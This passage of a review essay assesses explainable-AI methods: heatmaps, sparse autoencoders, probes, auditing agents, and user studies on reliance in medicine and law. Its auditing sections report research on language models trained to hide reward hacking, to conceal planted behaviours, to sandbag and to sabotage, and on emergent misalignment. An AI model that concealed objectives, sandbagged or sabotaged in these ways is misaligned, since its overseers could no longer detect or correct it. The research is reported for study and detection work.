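*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It uses a measure that works for every type of explanation to compare explanations from faulty and sound models, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Such a measure shows that the information is present in the explanations, but not whether a person would notice it, which the experiment with 200 participants tested.

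### Triggers hidden in an image classifier

A test set cannot reveal a fault that depends on something none of its pictures contain. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve faults, most of them of this kind, in a classifier with 1,000 categories. Planted faults like these are called trojans, and whatever sets one off is its trigger. A smiley-face patch made the network label pictures "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Redrawing a picture in the texture of elephant skin made the network label it "ice cream". Other triggers were ordinary objects, so the network might label a photograph containing a fork "cicada". The network lost only 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on normal pictures.

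Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods under favorable conditions, on pictures that already contained a trigger patch. Most of the methods did not reliably locate the patch better than an edge detector did.

They then tried feature synthesis, which needs no pictures of the trigger. A program starts with a random patch and keeps adjusting it until the network produces the suspicious output. If this works, a patch that makes the network output "cicada" will look something like a fork. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two of their own on 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single methods, people scored well above that but below 50%. Showing people the output of all nine methods at once gave the highest score, though its lead was not statistically significant. No method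 helped much with textures such as elephant skin.

A success rate below half is modest for a question with eight options, and a real developer would have no list to choose from. Still, it is hard to think of another method that could find the smiley patch using only ordinary test pictures, because none of them contains it. Forks, by contrast, do appear in ordinary photographs, and the network classified about 31% of those photographs as cicadas. A developer who looked through the pictures wrongly classified as cicadas would probably notice the forks without the help of an explanation.

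### Auditing games with language models

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden fault and other teams try to find it. In a well-known 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or getting high scores without doing what its trainers wanted, and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

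Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and no team can play again once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using AI agents instead, which can play the same game many times. An agent working alone won 13% of the time, and many of the losing agents had fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%.

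In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking it questions. Anthropic found that these tools and a search of the model's training data were both key to winning. But Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so their success rates may be lower on other models. Searching the training data can also make an explanation tool redundant. In a similar game, auditors who could search the data gained nothing from natural language autoencoders.

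AuditBench offers a much broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. One version flattered users, one favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on transcripts of an assistant behaving that way or on 40,000 invented documents reporting that it did. They then trained the models not to confess. They trained some only to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and also penalised others for confessing. These combinations produced 56 models.

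An AI agent questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was correct. With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many openings of plain text, without chat formatting, and had the model continue them, so it didn't need access to the model's internals. Two other tools that automatically wrote varied prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The table compares the best tool with five that read or alter activations.

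| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model to hide it | Average effect of the five internal tools, compared with chat | Success with plain-text continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Imitation | +6.7 points | 86.6% |
| Invented documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Less than 1 point | Modest gain over chat |
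| Transcripts | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points | Little or no gain |

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find hidden behaviour by looking inside models. Steering the models towards honesty even lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have. Sparse autoencoders helped in a few cases. When one model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, the agent discovered this in one run out of 16 using chat, in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with the better prompting tools.

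This result has two caveats. First, the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use the evidence it had. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder picked up components related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might get more out of the same tool. Second, the winning method probably benefits from how the researchers planted the faults. A model trained on documents about its own bad behaviour may write more of them when given plain text to continue, but a model whose fault arose by accident would not have been trained on such documents.

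Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game in which the hidden fault was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Teams that could only prompt the models failed to identify which ones were sandbagging.

Some audits may fail because the model doesn't reliably show its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen 3 14B model did. Seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues drew their main results from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama, so the problem may not affect the figures above. But it does affect anyone who uses the smaller models and counts every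 miss as a failure of the tool.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Planting one fault in a model sometimes produces another. A model that learns to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI with several kinds of bad training data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, its suggestions to a user who asked for ten ways to make money quickly included robbing a bank.

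To find out why, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and compared its 2.1 million components before and after the bad training. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on test questions, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in text by morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the badly trained models behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

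The proposed explanation is that the model learned many characters from its original training text, some of them nasty. A nasty character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice about cars, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other habits. The steering results are good evidence that the component influences the behaviour. The account of how training strengthened it is plausible but less certain. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models also wrote in their chains of thought about taking on a "bad boy persona", which independently supports the explanation.

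Misbehaviour appeared on the test questions when 25% of the health advice in the training data was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona component was already noticeably more active at 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment. In this case, looking inside the model revealed a problem with the training data before the behavioural test did. However, the experiment does not show that the models at 5% were hiding anything, and a developer could also have found the bad examples by checking the data.

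In a second case, a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems scored 0% on the same test questions, and its toxic persona component was also more active. Other behavioural tests did detect the problem in this case, showing more deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

Wang and colleagues did not use the explanation to repair the model trained on insecure code. They gave it 35 short training steps on secure code, which brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%. They acknowledge that their search was fairly easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it at will, and had copies of the model from just before and just after a brief period of training.

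### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

If the components of a sparse autoencoder really stand for concepts, they ought to be good at detecting them. A probe is the obvious rival. In its simplest form it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + ... + wn·an + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. An autoencoder-based probe is trained the same way, but it uses a few of the autoencoder's components instead of the raw activations. Researchers had reason to expect this probe to do better when examples are scarce or misleading, because a probe that can only choose among meaningful concepts should be less likely to fit noise.

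Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differ from the training data, and the sparse autoencoders underperformed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they had an advantage under four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but a detector that could combine both kinds of probe was not consistently better than one that combined only the simple methods.

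This is the section's clearest comparison between an interpretability tool and a good alternative, a simple probe, which also reads the model's activations but doesn't try to explain them. But the task suits probes, which need someone to name the concept and label examples of it first. Wang and colleagues had no label for "toxic persona" when they began. They report that autoencoders led them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler ways of working with activations, but they give no measurements. Kantamneni and colleagues did try some tasks closer to discovery, including spotting shortcuts and badly labelled datasets. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods.

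### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones in most respects. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. Natural shortcuts are often weaker and mixed with real knowledge. The COVID-19 networks, for example, seem to have learned some real signs of disease along with the markers.

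Most of the planted faults in image models are also confined to one place, which a heatmap can highlight. But in the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions could be used to identify the hospital. The blurred background is the planted fault most similar to this, and attribution methods failed to reveal it reliably even when the researchers knew about it.

Planted faults in language models have a similar weakness. Researchers usually add them with brief extra training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, readable part of the model's activations. A fault that develops throughout training might be spread more widely.

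Concealment, however, makes planted faults harder to find. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, whereas the horse classifier did nothing to hide its reliance on the tag. The AuditBench models are therefore a harder test than most accidental faults. Amodei worries about a capable model that deceives people for reasons of its own. Until someone catches such a model, nobody can measure whether the AuditBench models are as hard a test.

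This makes the failures more informative than the successes. An attribution method that cannot locate a bright patch covering a twelfth of the picture is unlikely to do better with a faint signal from a scanner. A success shows only that the tool can work when the fault is strong and the investigator knows there is something to find. Casper and colleagues, however, say it is unclear how much a failure on their benchmark should count against a tool.

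Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a tool wrongly flags a sound model. Suppose a developer audits 1,000 models, of which 10 have a hidden fault, with a method that finds 58% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound models. The method will catch about 6 of the 10 faulty models and flag about 50 of the 990 sound ones, so about eight out of nine flags will be false.

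*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include sound models. A person working with an automated auditor examined five models at Anthropic, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company but not to hide what they did. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the sound models. Coin tosses would classify all five correctly about 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but two sound models are far too few to estimate a rate of false alarms.

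## Experiments on how explanations change users' reliance

People who audit a model want to know what is wrong with it, but a doctor or loan officer usually only has to decide whether to accept its advice about one patient or applicant. An explanation helps them if it leads them to accept more of the right advice or reject more of the wrong advice.

Many studies instead measure trust by asking people how much they trust the system. In the husky experiment, for instance, students said whether they trusted the classifier but made no decisions with it. This kind of trust is a feeling, and it can rise while people's decisions get worse.

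### Appropriate reliance in numbers

Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans, each of which either shows a disease or does not. Working alone, the doctor would be right about 70 of them. An AI system is right about 80, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. Both are then right about 56 scans (70% of 80) and both wrong about 6. They disagree about the other 38, and the system is right in 24 of those and the doctor in 14. If the doctor never changes an answer that the system agrees with, only the disagreements matter:

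correct answers = 56 + right advice accepted (up to 24) + wrong advice rejected (up to 14)

The table applies this formula to some invented ways of handling the disagreements.

| What the doctor does or sees | Right advice accepted (of 24) | Wrong advice accepted (of 14) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always follows the system | 24 | 14 | 80 |
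| Sees only the system's answer | 18 | 7 | 81 |
| Also sees a persuasive explanation | 20 | 12 | 78 |
| Also sees an explanation that is easy to check | 20 | 4 | 86 |
| Always judges the advice correctly | 24 | 0 | 94 |

With the persuasive explanation, the doctor gives way in 32 disagreements instead of 25 and would probably report trusting the system more. But accuracy falls from 81% to 78%, which is worse than the system alone. With the explanation that is easy to check, the doctor gives way in 24 disagreements instead of 25 and makes five more correct diagnoses. A study that measured only how often people followed the advice would miss this improvement, because that number barely changes.

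The system is right in most of the disagreements, so even a doctor who couldn't tell good advice from bad would gain by following it more often. The persuasive explanation still does harm, because it adds five acceptances of wrong advice and only two of right advice.

An experiment that shows people only correct advice cannot detect this harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it has this limitation.

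### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study, people detecting fake hotel reviews were 51% accurate on their own and 75% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate. Anything that made people accept the AI's answers more often would have looked like an improvement, even though using the AI alone would have been more accurate.

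Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some people worked alone, while others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, an estimated percentage chance that the answer was right. A third set of groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually words highlighted by LIME, and for the LSAT it was a short argument written by the researchers. Each group had about 100 people.

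On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. People and AI together did better than either alone, but the explanations brought no measurable further improvement on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

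When the AI was wrong about a book review, however, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people found the book reviews easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less.

The AI's confidence was a strong baseline to compare the explanations against, because seven of its eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews were among the 25 reviews it was least confident about. Bansal and colleagues tried to use this by having the AI argue for both answers whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often on those reviews, as intended. But doubting bad advice only helps people who can then find the right answer, and the participants' accuracy did not improve significantly.

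Explanations can make people rely more on correct advice without making them rely more on incorrect advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports that heatmaps had this effect on people selecting job candidates without time pressure, but their overall performance did not improve.

### A formula anyone can read

LIME's highlights may not be faithful to the model, so people might do better with an exact account of how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people could see the model's formula:

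predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also made a version with eight inputs, again with the formula either visible or hidden. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for the apartments in the experiment, so people's decisions could differ only because of how the researchers presented the model.

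A careful reader could spot that the short formula overvalues bathrooms. It predicts a price of $1,516,000 for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and more than $1 million of that is for the bathrooms. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw a formula corrected this overestimate less than people who saw a black box. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in that experiment and about 0.3 in a second, in which 750 people saw prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

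People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, although they would have done better by copying the model's estimates. In the first experiment they also reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference had no visible effect on their estimates and did not recur in the second experiment.

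Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy with the numbers in the formula overlooked the apartment's odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people by showing some of them a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than people who saw a black box, but with it the two groups did about equally well.

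The formula was very useful to the researchers. They invented the three-bathroom apartment because the formula showed them that the model overvalued bathrooms. But they were looking for a weakness in the model, while the participants were trying to price an apartment.

### Doctors and biased advice

Doctors know much more about their patients' illnesses than most online workers know about Manhattan apartments, so they might make better use of an explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a systematically biased AI model. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The clinicians came from 13 American states and included physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.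 Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Jabbour and colleagues found that a normal model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, while a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations, which were images highlighting what the model had used, did not undo that loss. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses.

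The clinicians could therefore see the evidence of the bias. The result agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' experiment on planted faults, in which people who had not been warned did not clearly reject a faulty model after seeing its heatmaps. Jabbour and colleagues used written cases, so the clinicians could not examine a patient or order another test, which might have helped them catch more mistakes.

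In other medical studies, most of the improvement in accuracy came from the AI's prediction. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.34), but it increased clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

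### Clinical experiments from 2026

An explanation may also affect experts and the public differently. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses for a skin disease. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or a written explanation from a language model.

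MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that all the types of explanation made lay people more accurate, mostly because they recognised more harmless moles. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the physicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but they are not good evidence that lay people can tell when the AI is wrong, because deferring to a good model will also reduce false alarms.

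The format of an explanation can matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups for a radiology task. One group had no AI advice, and the others had a language model's standard output, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. The list, a format doctors also use, made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is surprising because Bansal and colleagues had found that arguing for a second answer made people agree with the AI less. The groups had only 23 to 30 physicians each, so the ranking of formats could change in a larger study.

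Doctors can also lose accuracy by trusting a system too little. Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026) describes a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, or with predictions and marks on the scan. Overall, they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. The AI was right 80% of the time, so they had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. The balance could differ for a less accurate system.

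When the AI was right and marked the scan, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI. Someone who is right 70% of the time without AI would then be right about 81% of the time. Yesil Science attributes much of the improvement to the marks, but this comparison cannot support that because it excludes cases where the AI was wrong and does not separate the effect of the marks from that of the prediction.

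### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when they noticed inconsistencies in its explanation.

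Readers also tend to overestimate how often such answers are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence after reading the models' explanations. It measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If people are 80% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those are right, the gap is 20 points. The error was much larger for people than for the models. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that readers did not get from the standard explanations.

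Letting people question an AI about its advice does not necessarily prevent over-reliance, which means accepting the advice when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested assistants that answered such questions, and people who reported more trust and a better understanding also tended to over-rely on the system. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment on screening proposals. A language model's recommendation to pass or reject, without an explanation, brought people's decisions closer to those of four experts, but adding a written rationale brought no further improvement.

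Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which the task was to find the missing piece of a pattern. The students could revise their answers after each step. The explanation was either a heatmap or text written by a language model.

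| What the students had seen | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| The AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| The answer and an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the answer, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. With so few students, the study could have missed a small effect of explanations on accuracy.

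Later writers have most often repeated the figures from a second experiment, in which Cohen and colleagues put 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten puzzles. Four of the groups had help from an AI that was right about six puzzles and wrong about four. Students who read a written explanation rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for students who saw the AI's probability for each option.

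The differences among the four groups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = .055). If the type of help made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear by chance about 5.5% of the time. A larger study might well find an effect, so this result doesn't show that explanations are harmless. A more serious problem is that the written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a different network trained on such puzzles. The groups may therefore have seen different wrong answers, some easier to reject than others.

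Cohen and colleagues later softened their conclusion. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they called the first version of their paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. They retitled the paper in the August 2026 revision and concluded that "no single support strategy is universally effective".

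Their third experiment supports the change. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six of the ten right.

| Task and type of help | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
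| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |

On the LSAT, only the students who saw the language model's explanations were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. They accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than the other groups. They also did better than students who read expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study. The paper reports identical test statistics for correcting mistakes and for overall accuracy, so one may be a copying error, but the lead in accuracy is large. These students still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

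Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. They acknowledge that the model and the quality of the explanations also differed between the tasks. The model's probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT, because it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

### Meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI and compared each combination with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average the combinations did worse, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g measures the difference between averages in standard deviations, so this is a fairly small loss. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The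 doctor with the persuasive explanation, who scored 78 with a system that scored 80, would be an example of such a loss.

This result concerns people working with AI in general, so it does not show what explanations add. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examines this by pooling 27 articles on classification tasks. On average, people with explained AI advice did better than people with no AI (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who saw AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it was a feature attribution, a set of similar examples or a counterfactual (a change to the input that would alter the prediction).

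I think Haag's result is the best current estimate of how explanations affect users' accuracy. But a small average effect can combine a benefit when the advice is right with harm when it is wrong, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' study. The average then depends partly on how much wrong advice the researchers chose to include. Cohen and colleagues made 40% of the advice wrong, twice the share in the head-scan trial.

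### When people can check the advice

People may ignore explanations for sensible reasons. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit. Suppose a right answer pays $1 and the AI is right 80% of the time. If checking would raise a person's chance of being right to 95%, it would earn them an extra 15 cents on average. Someone who would rather lose 15 cents than make the effort will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation can change that decision by making the check easier, but not if reading it takes as much work as solving the problem.

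Vasconcelos and colleagues studied over-reliance on AI using mazes and a simulated AI. Solving a large maze is slow, but people can check a proposed route by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall. Across five studies with 731 people, according to SmarterArticles, the difficulty of the task and of the explanation, and the money at stake, all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some of these conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier explanations failed because they did not make the AI's answers easier to check.

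This account fits most of the results above, although few of those experiments tested it. Highlighted words are not enough to tell whether a review is positive, so a careful person still has to read the whole review. A heatmap shows which part of an X-ray affected the prediction, but the doctor still has to decide what is there. A person can compare a written argument about an LSAT question with the passage it refers to, and a radiologist can compare each step of a diagnosis with the scan.

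In Genc and colleagues' *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), 4,302 people classified radiology reports, text that was also easy to check. Explanations improved their decisions. Some people switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong one, even though they had first been wrong too. The example of the invented doctor excluded this benefit because it assumed that the doctor would always keep an answer the AI agreed with.

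An argument that people can check may help them even if it isn't faithful to the model, like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. If a language model's argument is sound, a student can use it to answer an LSAT question even if the model reached its answer in some other way. Success in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help with debugging or safety.

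Having people form their own view first may also help. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. Those who then saw the model's formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who saw a black box. Xu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view.

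Explanations can also help people decide which cases to hand over entirely to an AI. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had first seen an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively.

People sometimes have to act on advice they cannot yet check. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant missed two payments, but cannot know from the file whether the applicant will repay the next loan. The officer may then learn more from the system's past results. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 people that compared five ways of reporting an AI's performance. Telling people how the AI had done on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI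 was confident and wrong, although they did not report understanding the system any better. Telling people its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions.

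## Surveys, professional practice and law

Explanations did little to improve most users' accuracy in the experiments, but survey respondents keep asking for them, and lawmakers have given some people a right to them. Surveys can show what people think a decision-maker owes them and whether they would give up accuracy to get it, but not that explanations work.

### The public

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 2,475 people in seven studies. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for each of twenty uses of AI to be explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made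 the decision and AI that only advised a person. The average across all uses was 3.70 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one. In both, high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones.

In another study, people rated the importance of explanation for AI models that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. They rated it slightly less important for the more accurate models, but the average rating never fell below 3.72.

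None of these questions required respondents to consider what they would give up for an explanation. Neither did a small survey in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (Alamoudi and Solaiman, 2026), about a system that sorts patients' reviews. About 84% of the 60 respondents thought it important to know why the system classified a review as it did, and about 82% said explanations would increase their trust.

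Nussberger and colleagues then asked people to trade off accuracy against explainability on a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI to a completely explainable but not at all accurate one. On average, people favored accuracy, both in a first group of 112 and in a representative American sample of 1,344. They favored it more strongly when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce, although other participants had rated explanation most important under those same conditions. The two findings are compatible, because someone hoping for a scarce vaccine can want both more accuracy and more explanation, and still want accuracy more.

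The preference for accuracy was fairly weak. The test statistics imply that the average answer in the larger group was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly 40% favoured explanation. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned mistakes, may have made accuracy more attractive. The slider questions covered vaccines, hurricane relief, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights, but not parole, where the first participants had cared most about explanation.

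For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) put four cases, including one on criminal justice, to two citizens' juries in England in February 2019. The organisers chose 18 people for each jury so that its members resembled the population. Over five days the jurors heard expert witnesses and discussed whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate.

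For each case they voted on three types of system. An expert system gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. A random forest was as accurate as the expert, and people could find out which inputs mattered but not how they mattered. A deep neural network was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

| Case | Thought an explanation very or fairly important | Chose the expert system | Chose the random forest | Chose the neural network |
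|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 28% | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Kidney transplants | 36% | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 67% | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 72% | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Jurors reasoned that an accurate diagnosis saves lives, and that a transplant patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. But a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted that there was a single best candidate for the system to find. In the criminal justice case, one juror thought accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective. That is a sensible reason to discount a system's test score, and the same problem affects the crime forecaster that predicts police records rather than crime.

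Only 36 people served on the juries, and the witnesses may have influenced them. In the medical cases the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. The juries also disagreed about recruitment, with the Manchester jurors splitting evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 in Coventry choosing the random forest. The researchers fixed the accuracy levels in advance, so the votes don't show whether explanation reduces accuracy.

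Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a right to an explanation in all circumstances might go against citizens' preferences, and recommend separate rules for each field. Their findings informed guidance for organisations from the Information Commissioner's Office (the British data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute.

### Clinicians and patients

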